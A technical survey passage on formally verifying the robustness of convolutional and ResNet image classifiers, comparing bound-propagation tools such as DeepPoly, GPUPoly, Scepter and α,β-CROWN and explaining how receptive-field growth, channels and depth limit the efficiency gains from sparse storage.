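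The second setting, γ, determines which ReLUs get a binary factor. An unstable ReLU whose range lies almost entirely on one side of zero gets the ordinary triangle relaxation instead, and a larger γ extends this to more evenly balanced ranges. When ρ and γ are both zero, the reachable set is exact. Otherwise it contains outputs the network can't produce, so the method is sound but may fail to prove a property that holds. Unlike CNN-Abs, it has no loop that refines the network after finding a false counterexample.

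Zhang and Xu tested two convolutional MNIST networks on 1,000 random images. Every pixel at or above a brightness threshold (on a scale up to 255) could drop to any value between zero and a small upper limit. The table compares the share of images proved robust and the mean time with those of α-CROWN, an incomplete method.

| Network | Threshold | Upper limit | Hybrid zonotopes | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
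| Small | 245 | 2.55 | 86.2% (0.51 s) | 86.2% (0.26 s) |
| Small | 230 | 3.8 | 80.9% (0.71 s) | 80.9% (0.34 s) |
| Small | 200 | 12.75 | 69.2% (1.75 s) | 67.9% (0.59 s) |
| Large | 245 | 2.55 | 86.5% (0.81 s) | 86.5% (0.32 s) |
| Large | 230 | 3.8 | 80.5% (1.42 s) | 80.4% (0.41 s) |
| Large | 200 | 12.75 | 68.8% (3.60 s) | 66.7% (0.66 s) |

The extra precision helps mainly in the hardest setting, where hybrid zonotopes verified 13 more images on the small network and 21 more on the large one. They took about three times as long as α-CROWN on the small network and 5.5 times as long on the large one. Zhang and Xu don't give the values of ρ and γ for these tests, so it is unclear whether any of the results are exact. A comparison with an exact verifier would have shown how many of the remaining images have a counterexample.

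They also reduced a larger CIFAR-10 network with four convolutions and two dense layers. The table shows each layer's neuron count before and after the reduction, for two pixel limits.

| Layer | Original | Limit 0.001 | Limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 32,768 | 2,613 | 2,752 |
| Second convolution | 8,192 | 251 | 513 |
| Third convolution | 16,384 | 115 | 114 |
| Fourth convolution | 4,096 | 176 | 113 |
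| First dense layer | 512 | 56 | 51 |
| Second dense layer | 512 | 84 | 269 |

About 5% of the neurons remain at the smaller limit and 6% at the larger one. The reduction is weakest in the last dense layer, which keeps more than half its neurons at the larger limit. Reducing the network and computing the reachable set took 3.2 seconds on average. Zhang and Xu don't report how many CIFAR-10 images they could prove robust this way, so it is unclear whether the reduced network was still precise enough to be useful.

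## Computing bounds while storing only each neuron's window

Exact verifiers can merge neurons to get a smaller network to search. They can also keep the whole network and compute each bound faster, as the leading ones do. Those verifiers run branch and bound, computing new bounds for every case, and one image can require thousands of cases. The time per bound therefore limits how much of the search they can finish in the time allowed. In a convolutional network, most of the multiplications needed to compute a bound are by zero, and a verifier can skip them by storing only each neuron's window.

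### Fast bounds inside an exact search

An MILP solver gets the bounds for each case from a linear program. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that this takes too long on large networks. Most current verifiers therefore pass linear bounds through the layers without a solver. *Fast and Complete* (2020) used such bounds, from the methods CROWN and DeepPoly, as the bounding step of an exact search. α,β-CROWN, which won the VNN-COMP competition in 2024, does the same.

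The bounds are incomplete on their own because they relax every unstable ReLU. Branch and bound compensates by splitting a ReLU with input x into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and the ReLU is linear in each. Once no unstable ReLUs remain, no relaxation is needed, and a case that still violates the property contains a counterexample.

The bound for a case must also use the new condition. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on a score f for the case x ≥ 0. For any β ≥ 0, f is at least f − βx in this case, so a lower bound on f − βx over all allowed pictures is also a lower bound on f in this case. The verifier adjusts β to make the bound as high as possible. For example, if f = x and x lies between −1 and 1, β = 0 gives a bound of −1 and β = 1 gives the exact minimum, 0.

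Faster bounds extend the search only modestly, because the number of possible cases doubles with each ReLU split. With 1,000 seconds and one second per bound, a verifier can examine about 1,000 cases, roughly enough to split ten ReLUs in every combination. At a millisecond per bound, it can examine a million cases, enough for about 20 ReLUs. Real searches go deeper because they discard many cases early.

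### Substituting backwards

CROWN and DeepPoly bound a neuron's input by backward substitution. They write the input as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, replace each output with a linear bound in terms of the layer before that, and repeat until only pixels remain. Substituting the pixel ranges into the final expression gives a numerical bound.

Take again the pixel t between −1 and 1, with y₁ = max(t, 0), y₂ = max(−t, 0) and x = y₁ + y₂ − 1.5, for which interval arithmetic gave an upper bound of 0.5. The upper edges of the two ReLU triangles are y₁ ≤ 0.5t + 0.5 and y₂ ≤ −0.5t + 0.5. Substituting both gives

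x ≤ (0.5t + 0.5) + (−0.5t + 0.5) − 1.5 = −0.5

The terms in t cancel, so the bound reflects that y₁ and y₂ can't both be large. The bound is exact, and computing it takes a few additions and no solver.

An unstable ReLU with input range l to u has the upper line y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l) and a lower line y ≥ λx, for any slope λ from 0 to 1. For an upper bound, the verifier uses the upper line where the coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. A stable ReLU needs only one line, with slope 1 or 0.

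For a whole layer, the coefficients form a matrix with one row for each neuron that needs a bound. Each step backwards multiplies this matrix by a layer's weights or scales its columns by the ReLU slopes. These slopes depend on l and u, so the verifier must process the layers in order and repeat the substitution for each one. According to Müller and colleagues, this takes on the order of n²N³ operations for n layers of N neurons when the matrices are dense.

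### Two convolutions in one dimension

*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of small windows with a one-dimensional network. A convolution of width 3 turns seven inputs x₀ to x₆ into five values h₀ to h₄. A ReLU turns each hⱼ into rⱼ, and another convolution of width 3 produces the outputs y₀, y₁ and y₂. Both convolutions have one channel, stride 1 and no padding.

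Suppose the second convolution has weights 2, 4 and 6. Then y₀ = 2r₀ + 4r₁ + 6r₂, and the other outputs use the same weights shifted by one or two places. Each output depends on three of the five middle neurons, and we need to store only three numbers to describe the whole matrix.

For a lower bound, the verifier replaces each rⱼ by λⱼhⱼ. The slope depends on the range of hⱼ, which differs between positions because the pixels differ. With slopes of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the coefficients are:

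| | h₀ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The zeros stay in place because a slope times zero is zero. But the rows no longer repeat, so the verifier has to store nine numbers instead of three.

The next step replaces each hⱼ by its own sum of three inputs. If the first convolution has weights 1, 3 and −1, the bound for the first output becomes

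y₀ ≥ 2x₀ + 8x₁ + 7x₂ + 7x₃ − 3x₄

The coefficient of x₂ is 2 × (−1) + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 7, because h₀, h₁ and h₂ all depend on x₂. Each output now depends on five of the seven inputs, so there are 15 coefficients to store instead of 21.

Without the ReLUs, the two convolutions would combine into a single convolution of width 5 with repeated weights, except near the border if the second convolution uses padding. The ReLUs break this repetition, so each window needs its own coefficients, which take up much more storage on large grids. For a 32×32 grid, they take 1,024 times as much storage as one copy of the kernel.

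Storing only each neuron's window can still take much less space than storing a full matrix. In the MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, the second layer's filters have 8,192 different weights. After the step through the first layer's ReLUs, the second layer's 1,568 neurons have up to 256 separate coefficients each, or about 401,000 in total, compared with 4.9 million in a full matrix. Carrying these back to the pixels takes about 3.9 billion multiplications with full matrices and 6.4 million with windows. The arithmetic falls by a factor of 600 and the storage by a factor of only 12, because both matrices in the product are mostly zeros.

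### How verifiers store the windows

GPUPoly stores a small dense block for each neuron, with one coefficient for each member of its dependence set. In an example from Müller and colleagues, a neuron depends on a 3×3×2 block of a 5×5×2 layer and on a 4×4×2 block of the 6×6×2 layer before it. GPUPoly therefore keeps 18 of 50 coefficients at one step and 32 of 72 at the next. All neurons in a layer have blocks of the same shape, so a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel.

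The older CPU version of DeepPoly also left out the zeros, but it stored lists of neuron indices and coefficients, which are harder to process in parallel. On an MNIST network with 88,000 neurons and standard training, both versions proved robustness for 428 of 495 images. The median time was 271 seconds for the older version and 0.27 seconds for GPUPoly. Since both versions leave out the zeros, the speed-up must come mainly from the regular blocks, the GPU and a shortcut for stable neurons.

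α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from the library auto_LiRPA. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) describes how the library computes linear bounds, either forwards from the input or backwards from the last layer to the first. For convolutions, auto_LiRPA stores the coefficients as patches, each covering one neuron's window instead of a full row.

Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, developed a common format for such patterns. Their compiler, Neuton, takes a description of how to bound a single neuron (27 lines for DeepPoly) and produces a program that bounds whole layers. It divides the coefficient matrix into blocks that line up with the network's layers:

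- A stencil block stores a convolution's kernel once.
- A diagonal block stores one slope for each ReLU.
- A window block stores separate coefficients for every window.
- A dense block stores every entry.

The block types determine what each backward step produces:

| Coefficients so far | Next layer backwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stencil | ReLU | Window |
| Window | ReLU | Window |
| Window | Convolution | Window, usually wider |
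| Dense | ReLU or convolution | Dense |

When a bound is computed backward from a convolutional neuron, its weights stop repeating at the first ReLU it reaches. It still involves only a window of neurons at each earlier convolution, although that window can grow to cover the whole layer. Bounds computed from a dense layer or from the output scores have no such window.

### A million neurons in 34.5 milliseconds

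Müller and colleagues ran GPUPoly on large CIFAR-10 networks with shortcut connections (ResNets), using the first 1,000 test images. The table shows how many images each network classified correctly and how many of those GPUPoly proved robust.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Pixel limit | Correct | Proved robust | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Adversarial examples | 1/500 | 823 | 648 | 397 s |
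| ResNet18 | 558,000 | Provable bound | 8/255 | 372 | 268 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | Provable bound | 8/255 | 356 | 229 | 34.5 ms |

The time for ResNet34 comes from the final version of the paper. The abstract for the conference proceedings gave Müller and colleagues' result as about 22 seconds.

Training, rather than small windows, explains the speed in the last two rows. The two ResNet18 networks have the same architecture, yet GPUPoly was about 23,000 times faster on the one trained for provable bounds, even with a pixel limit 16 times larger. GPUPoly begins with interval arithmetic and, like MIPVerify, stops tightening a neuron's bounds once the sign of its input is known. It then removes that neuron's row from the matrix. Training for provable bounds makes most neurons stable, so few rows remain. This shortcut fails on a minority of images, which then take orders of magnitude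 longer than the median.

The 229 proofs for ResNet34 cover 64% of the images it classified correctly, but only 23% of all the images. GPUPoly is incomplete, so the other 127 correctly classified images may or may not have an adversarial example.

### Choosing the layout in advance

Compact storage requires extra bookkeeping. Before each multiplication, a program such as Neuton has to determine which blocks overlap, what shape the result will have and which routine to call. The main processor repeats this work for every image, and the graphics processor is idle in the meantime.

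The answers usually depend only on the architecture. In the one-dimensional example, two kernels of width 3 produce windows of width 5, whatever the weights, slopes or pixels. Singh and colleagues built Scepter to make all such decisions once for each architecture. Scepter produces a fixed list of numerical operations that a verifier can reuse for other weights, pictures and pixel limits.

One difficulty is that Neuton's programs choose which terms to replace next by checking which coefficients are nonzero, and those coefficients are unknown before the calculation starts. Scepter instead follows the network's connections and replaces every term whose coefficient could be nonzero. Some of these coefficients turn out to be zero, and replacing their terms changes nothing. Singh and colleagues prove that the final bounds equal those of the original program in exact arithmetic.

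### Sparse storage and advance compilation compared

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of sparse storage by switching it off in Neuton. Methods that use linear bounds, such as DeepPoly, became 2.7 to 3.8 times slower on average. Across all eight methods tested, peak memory grew by a factor of 8.6. Without sparse storage, every method ran out of memory on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 neurons, so on larger networks it may matter more for making the analysis possible than for making it faster.

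These factors don't isolate the effect of windows, because many of the 32 test networks were fully connected. In those networks, the format still saves space by leaving out unrelated layers and storing only the diagonal for ReLUs. Even with sparse storage, Neuton ran DeepPoly at only 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA.

Neuton and Scepter use the same storage format, so the gain from preparing the program in advance is separate from any gain due to storage. On ten networks, Singh and colleagues found that advance preparation alone made DeepPoly 10.6 times faster than in Neuton. Passing the prepared program to a general-purpose compiler made it a further 1.8 times faster. The same compiler made Neuton's original programs at least 2.2 times slower, because it could not handle the layout decisions mixed in with the arithmetic.

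The next table shows how many times faster Scepter computed DeepPoly bounds than each of three other tools. Each speedup is a geometric mean over the networks that both Scepter and the other tool completed.

| Compared with | Under 10,000 neurons | 10,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 1 million | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | 8.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| GPUPoly | 6.0 | 6.6 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
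| Neuton | 32 | 26 | 31 | 31 |

The overall figures mostly reflect small networks. Of the 44 networks tested, 28 had fewer than 10,000 neurons, and 18 of those were fully connected. The advantage over auto_LiRPA shrinks as networks grow, probably because arithmetic takes more of the time and both tools skip most of the zeros.

GPUPoly also stores every coefficient as an interval to cover rounding errors, which doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Scepter's proof of equal bounds assumes exact arithmetic, so part of its lead over GPUPoly comes from a weaker guarantee.

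### What the runs on ResNet50 and VGG-16 proved

The two largest networks in the Scepter tests were a ResNet50 for CIFAR-10, with 2.94 million neurons, and a VGG-16 for ImageNet, with 13.6 million. Scepter completed DeepPoly on both within the 1,000-second limit. None of the other DeepPoly tools tested finished on a network larger than a ResNet34 with about 968,000 neurons, on which GPUPoly took 492 seconds per image and Scepter took 45. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

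In this comparison, every tool substitutes backwards for all neurons, including stable ones. Singh and colleagues also tested skipping stable neurons, as in GPUPoly's own paper. GPUPoly then completed ResNet50 too, in 664 seconds against Scepter's 99. On ResNet34, skipping reduced GPUPoly's time from 492 seconds to 0.41, and Scepter's from 45 seconds to 0.30. For this network, which was trained for provable bounds, skipping stable neurons saved far more time than compiling in advance.

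A completed run produces bounds, but they may be too loose to prove anything. Singh and colleagues state that Scepter certifies ResNet50 and VGG-16, with pixel limits of 0.00004 and 0.000075 respectively. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, one step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is roughly 100 times the limit for ResNet50 and 50 times the limit for VGG-16. No other image made of whole brightness steps therefore lies within either limit. The runs show that the analysis fits in memory at this scale, but they provide almost no information about useful robustness. GPUPoly's 229 proofs for ResNet34 used a limit nearly 800 times Scepter's limit for ResNet50.

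The runs are also far too slow for an exact search that recomputes every bound in every case. One DeepPoly run took 190 seconds on ResNet50 and 909 seconds on VGG-16, so a thousand cases would take about two days on ResNet50 and ten and a half days on VGG-16. A verifier can instead keep the hidden neurons' bounds from the start of the search and recompute only the output's bounds, which makes each case much faster but its bounds looser. Windows help less with this step because the output's coefficients usually cover whole layers. Each multiplication by a convolution still skips the zeros, however.

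### Splitting the input

Singh and colleagues also tested whether faster bounds lead to more proofs. They used input splitting, which divides the set of allowed inputs into smaller regions and bounds the network on each. Smaller regions give tighter bounds. Because the network stays the same, Scepter can reuse one prepared program for every region.

The main test gave each tool 25 seconds to prove each of 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. Both tools used the same splitting procedure, and Scepter proved all 80 properties while auto_LiRPA proved 12. Scepter processed only 5.4 times as many regions per second, however, and needed up to 19 seconds per property, so auto_LiRPA might have proved the rest with about 100 seconds each. On a second set of 36 problems about control systems, with 100 seconds each, Scepter solved 33 and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

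These additional proofs are evidence for advance compilation, not for small windows, because the controller is not an image classifier. Input splitting is poorly suited to images because halving every pixel's range once in a 28×28 image would produce 2^784 regions. Exact verifiers for images therefore usually split ReLUs. Splitting ReLUs also changes only the bounds and slopes, so Scepter's approach could probably speed up these searches too, but Singh and colleagues did not test this.

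### Cuts from cases already proved safe

Tighter bounds can also make a search finish sooner. GCP-CROWN, an earlier bounding method, took cuts from an MILP solver and included them in its own fast bounds. This worked well on small networks, but on large ones the solver may find no cuts before time runs out.

Zhou and colleagues get cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the case in which two ReLUs, with binary variables z₁ and z₃, are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active, so the verifier can add

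z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

to every other case. Unlike the cuts for a single ReLU, this one may exclude things the network really does, but only on inputs that the verifier has already proved safe. In general, if a safe case has p ReLUs fixed as active, the sum of their binary variables minus the sum for the ReLUs fixed as inactive is at most p − 1.

A cut with fewer variables excludes more cases, so Zhou and colleagues score how much each split contributed to the proof and try to remove the less important splits. For example, if the case is still safe with only the third ReLU fixed as inactive, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which makes that ReLU active in all remaining cases. They also run many shallow searches before the main search to collect cuts for it.

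The method doesn't rely on small windows, because the length of such a cut depends on the number of splits, not on how many inputs each ReLU has. α,β-CROWN consistently verified more properties with this method, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks that were too large for the solver's cuts.

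## How depth, channels and dense layers use up the saving

Many of the savings described so far rely on each neuron depending on only a small part of the picture. That part grows with every layer, and networks that classify photographs are usually much deeper than the two-convolution example.

### How fast the window grows

To follow the growth from the pixels upwards, let R be the width of a neuron's receptive field in pixels, and J the distance in pixels between the fields of two neighbouring neurons. Both are 1 for the pixels themselves. A layer with kernel width k and stride s changes them as follows:

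- new R = R + (k − 1) × J
- new J = J × s

The formula for R holds because the neuron reads k neighbours in a row, and each one's field starts J pixels after the last.

In a stack of 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, J stays at 1 and R grows by 2 per layer, so a neuron in layer L has a field 2L + 1 pixels wide. Going back j layers from that neuron, it depends on a block of (2j + 1) × (2j + 1) positions. With C channels at each position, the number of earlier ReLUs behind the neuron is

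C × (3² + 5² + … + (2L − 1)²) = C × (L(4L² − 1)/3 − 1)

For large L this is roughly (4/3)CL³. The table applies the formula to a neuron in the middle of a 32×32 image, with 32 channels in every layer and padding that keeps the grid at 32×32. In the last row, the blocks stop growing once they fill the grid.

| Layer of the neuron | Pixels behind it | Earlier ReLUs behind it | Earlier ReLUs in total | Share |
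|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 288 | 32,768 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 121 | 5,248 | 131,072 | 4% |
| 10 | 441 | 42,528 | 294,912 | 14% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 174,560 | 491,520 | 36% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 698,848 | 1,015,808 | 69% |

In layer 5, a program for one neuron can leave out 96% of the earlier ReLUs. By layer 16, the receptive field covers the whole image. The program can still leave out almost two thirds of the earlier ReLUs, because the blocks it must include get smaller in layers closer to the neuron, but 174,560 remain. Neurons near the border depend on less, and at a corner of layer 16 the receptive field contains only 17×17 real pixels.

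The region that one input pixel can affect grows with depth at the same rate as a neuron's receptive field. A pixel in the middle of the image can change 9 positions in the first layer, 121 in the fifth and all 1,024 in the sixteenth. Replacing unaffected neurons with constants therefore helps mainly in the early layers.

A neuron's equation has 9C coefficients in layer 16, just as in layer 2, so the constraints of the whole network stay sparse at any depth. Other savings shrink with depth because they depend on all the earlier neurons that feed into a given neuron. These include small programs for single neurons and compact storage of coefficients carried back to the pixels. A program that goes back only two or three layers stays the same size at any depth, but it gives looser bounds.

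### Strides and pooling

Strides and pooling multiply J, which makes the field grow faster. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) list the fields for two well-known networks that classify 224×224 photographs. One of them, VGG-16, has 13 convolutions of 3×3 in five groups, with 2×2 pooling at stride 2 after each group. After the five pooling layers, the fields are 6, 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels wide.

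The recurrence reproduces these numbers. The third group, for example, starts with R = 16 and J = 4. Its three convolutions add 8 pixels each and bring R to 40, and the pooling layer adds 4 more. The last convolution in VGG-16 has a field of 196 pixels, but without pooling the 13 convolutions would give a field of only 27. AlexNet has only five convolutions, but its first kernel is 11×11 with stride 4, and its field reaches 167 pixels after the last pooling layer.

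Pooling also reduces the number of ReLUs by leaving fewer positions in later layers, but each remaining neuron depends on a larger share of the positions in earlier layers. A central neuron in VGG-16's last convolution depends on 25% of the positions at the end of the fourth group, 67% at the end of the second and 75% in the first layer.

### More channels

A small window limits how many positions a neuron reads, but the neuron reads every channel at each position. Doubling the channels throughout a network doubles both each neuron's fan-in and the number of ReLUs at every position, so a layer has four times as many nonzeros.

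As in the example network, this doesn't change the factor saved by convolution, which is the number of grid positions divided by k². In VGG-16, that factor falls from about 5,600 for the first group's 224×224 grid to about 22 for the last group's 14×14 grid.

Meanwhile, the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. A neuron in the last group has a window of only 3 × 3 positions, but it takes 9 × 512 = 4,608 inputs, almost six times as many as a dense neuron connected to a whole MNIST image.

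The encodings that depend most strongly on fan-in grow the most as channels are added. The full family of inequalities for one ReLU has 2⁹ = 512 members for a 3×3 window over one channel and 2²⁸⁸ over 32 channels. The counter for a binarized neuron quadruples in size when the number of channels doubles. Truth-table networks avoid this growth only by limiting each filter to a few channels.

More channels also make the search larger. A neuron in layer 5 of the stack above depends on 164C earlier ReLUs, which is 5,248 for 32 channels and 83,968 for 512. Their share of the network stays at 4%, but the size of the search depends on how many of them are unstable.

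### Why a question about the class involves the whole network

The convolutional part of VGG-16 outputs a 7×7 grid with 512 channels, or 25,088 values, and each of the 4,096 neurons in the next layer takes all of them as input. This dense layer has 103 million weights, far more than all the convolutions together, but it hardly lengthens the encoding. Written out as matrices, the convolutions have about 15 billion nonzero entries, because each weight is repeated at every position, and the dense layers add less than 1% to that. The main effect of the dense layers is that every later neuron depends on every part of the image.

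Many newer networks average each channel over the whole grid instead of using a large dense layer. The average has few coefficients, but every score still depends on every position. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, compute each position's new value as a weighted average over all positions, with weights that depend on the image. After one such layer, every neuron's field can cover the whole image.

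Robustness concerns the class scores, so proving it involves all these connections. The problem still splits into small parts in one case, when a score is a plain sum of contributions from different positions, their receptive fields don't overlap, and the pixels vary independently. The largest possible score is then the sum of the largest possible contributions, and a separate small program can find each of these exactly.

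If the receptive fields overlap, adding the separate maxima gives only an upper bound, because one contribution may be largest when a shared pixel is bright and another when it is dark. After VGG-16's last pooling layer, the fields are 212 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, so neighbouring fields share most of their pixels. VGG-16 also has ReLUs after the grid, so its scores aren't plain sums of the contributions.

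### Outputs that cover only part of the picture

Some networks produce a separate output for each location. A segmentation network, for instance, labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or lung. Only changes to pixels within an output's receptive field can change its label.

If the stack of five convolutions above produced such a map, the verifier could check its 1,024 positions with separate programs, each containing at most 5,248 ReLUs. Together these programs would contain up to 41 times as many ReLUs as the network, because neighbouring programs share ReLUs. But 1,024 searches over 5,248 ReLUs each still have a far smaller worst case than one search over all 131,072.

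Designers want large receptive fields for this task. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that each output pixel needs a field big enough to include all the relevant information. A small patch of grey could be road, wall or sky. Because the fields are large, local outputs don't guarantee small programs.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, write that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification". For large networks that segment lung X-rays, their verifier uses a probabilistic method instead. It runs the network on a random sample of allowed inputs, trains a simpler model to imitate the outputs, and uses further samples to estimate how large the simpler model's errors can be. It then computes a set that should contain nearly all of the network's outputs.

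Tumlin and colleagues also tested the method on TinyYOLO, a network that finds objects in pictures. It confirmed three robustness properties in 111 to 132 seconds each, using 9,230 calibration samples per property. The method guarantees, with at least 99.9% confidence, that a new random sample has at least a 99.9% chance of producing an output inside the computed set. Up to one sample in a thousand could produce an output outside the set, and an attacker would look for those samples.

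Exact verifiers have had some success with small-scale object detection. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified YOLO network that takes 52×52 colour images and proposes five boxes in each cell of a 13×13 grid. The property holds if, for every allowed image, at least one box still detects the same object. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 61 of 72 problems.

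A verifier can prove this property by finding one box that is right on every allowed picture, and that proof involves only the box's receptive field. But the property can also hold when different boxes are right on different pictures, and then the verifier has to consider several boxes together. The network's designers had also trained it on adversarial examples with a penalty on large weights, so the result doesn't show how much the local outputs helped.

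### Small influence is not zero influence

Most pixels in a large receptive field have very little effect on the neuron's value. Luo and colleagues measure a pixel's influence by the derivative of that value with respect to the pixel, and call the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

Central pixels have more influence because more paths lead from them to the neuron. With five single-channel 3×3 convolutions, equal weights and no ReLUs, the numbers of paths from the 11 pixels along one dimension of the receptive field are 1, 5, 15, 30, 45, 51, 45, 30, 15, 5 and 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 51 × 51 = 2,601 times the influence of a corner pixel. The middle 7×7 pixels have 90% of the total influence but make up only 40% of the field.

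Luo and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the influence approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. For 3×3 kernels with equal weights, the standard deviation is √(2L/3) pixels after L layers. After 16 layers it is 3.3 pixels, so the region within two standard deviations of the center is about 13 pixels wide, compared with 33 for the full receptive field. They measured roughly the same growth in artificial networks with random weights and ReLUs.

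An exact verifier can't use the smaller region as its window. If the weights in the five-layer stack are scaled so that the total influence is 1, and every pixel can change by up to 0.1, then the neuron can also change by up to 0.1. The 72 pixels outside the middle 7×7 block account for almost 0.01 of that. If the middle pixels can bring a wrong label only to within 0.005 of winning, whether an adversarial example exists depends on the outer pixels.

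ReLUs create a further problem because the derivative describes only very small changes around one picture. If a ReLU is off for that picture, a pixel that acts only through this ReLU has a derivative of zero, but a larger change can switch the ReLU on. A verifier can replace the outer pixels' contribution with an interval proved wide enough to contain it, but the verification is then no longer exact.

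### Small fan-in does not make the problem easy

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, study how hard verification is in general. The problem is to decide whether a network has an input that satisfies given linear conditions and produces an output that satisfies others. For robustness, the input conditions would describe the allowed pictures, and the output conditions would require a wrong label to score highest. Sälzer and Lange prove that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing gaps in the Reluplex paper's original proof. A method that solved every case in polynomial time would therefore prove that P equals NP.

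Their proof that the problem is hard even with a single hidden layer turns a SAT formula with three literals per clause into a network:

1. Give each true/false variable an input x between 0 and 1.
2. Add the ReLUs max(½ − x, 0) and max(x − ½, 0) for each variable. Their sum is ½ if x is exactly 0 or 1, and smaller otherwise.
3. Add one ReLU for each clause. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" it computes max(x₃ − x₁ − x₂, 0). When the inputs are 0 or 1, this is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it doesn't.
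4. Let the output be the total from step 2 minus the total from step 3.

With n variables, the output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. It can reach n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution.

No ReLU in this network has more than three inputs, but the output neuron takes input from all of them. Another of Sälzer and Lange's theorems shows that the problem remains NP-hard when every neuron, including the output neuron, has at most two inputs with nonzero weights, although the network then needs more layers. The problem is also NP-hard when all weights and constants come from three values (zero, a positive value and a negative value), so repeated weights don't make it easy either.

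These theorems limit how many inputs a neuron has but not where those inputs are. A clause can combine any three variables, whereas a convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions in a grid and uses the same weights at every position. The proofs therefore don't directly cover convolutional networks with small windows and few channels. The hardness carries over if the number of channels is unlimited, because a convolution on a one-position grid is a fully connected layer.

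A local output, by contrast, can be verified in polynomial time if the depth, kernel size and number of channels are fixed. It then depends on a fixed number of ReLUs, however large the image. Sälzer and Lange show that polynomial time is enough when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, since a verifier can try every combination of active and inactive ReLUs and solve a linear program for each. But the output that depends on 5,248 ReLUs could have 2^5,248 combinations, so this guarantee has no practical value there.

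NP-completeness concerns the worst case and doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to verify. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 networks built in much the same way from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all of them.

### Designing networks that keep the saving

A designer can keep receptive fields small by using few layers and little pooling, but this lowers accuracy. Deep networks with large receptive fields exceed 90% on CIFAR-10, while Benamira and colleagues' ordinary network with 7×7 patches reaches 66%.

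Sparse weights reduce the fan-in but leave the depth unchanged. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, make a trained network sparse one layer at a time. For each layer, they solve a linear program that minimises the total size of the weights and biases, which pushes many of them to zero. For a set of validation examples, the constraints keep the input to every ReLU on the same side of zero and every predicted label unchanged.

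The experiments tested convolutional networks on two medical tasks, with a separate network trained for each patient. The table compares the original networks with the sparse ones and with networks whose small weights were simply set to zero. The last column shows the largest increase in the number of examples that either of two incomplete verifiers proved robust.

| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, small weights removed | Accuracy, optimised | Proofs, optimised against original |
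|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epileptic seizures | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% | up to 24 times |
| Irregular heartbeats | 91.5% | 90.7% | 92.0% | up to 34 times |

On the seizure data, the optimised networks had about 40% more zeros than those with small weights removed. When Baninajjar and colleagues removed enough small weights to match this sparsity, accuracy fell to 68.4%. Accuracy therefore depends on which weights are removed as well as how many.

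A convolution can also have a large fan-in. The seizure networks take a signal over time as input, and their second layer has kernels 200 steps wide over three channels, which gives 600 inputs per neuron.

Baninajjar and colleagues used the exact verifier Marabou only on a small fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 50 neurons. They asked 1,800 questions, one for each wrong label of each of 200 images, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Marabou produced 41 proofs for the original network and 1,237 for the sparse one, while timeouts fell from 954 to 288.

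Part of this gain comes from a change in behaviour, since in 269 cases the original network had a counterexample and the sparse one was provably robust. On larger dense networks, more than 75% of the cases timed out, so sparse weights alone did not make exact verification practical.

### Deep networks in the verification competition

Several verifiers now solve every problem in the easier benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists six tools that each settled all 72 problems in one benchmark. The 2025 results are more informative about depth. The table shows how that year's winner, α,β-CROWN, did on different kinds of image networks.

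| Network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets with 17 or 19 convolutions, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| ResNet with 17 convolutions, TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Convolutional networks with 4 or 6 layers, indoor objects | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Binarized convolutional networks, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
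| Seven dense layers of 250 | 180 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

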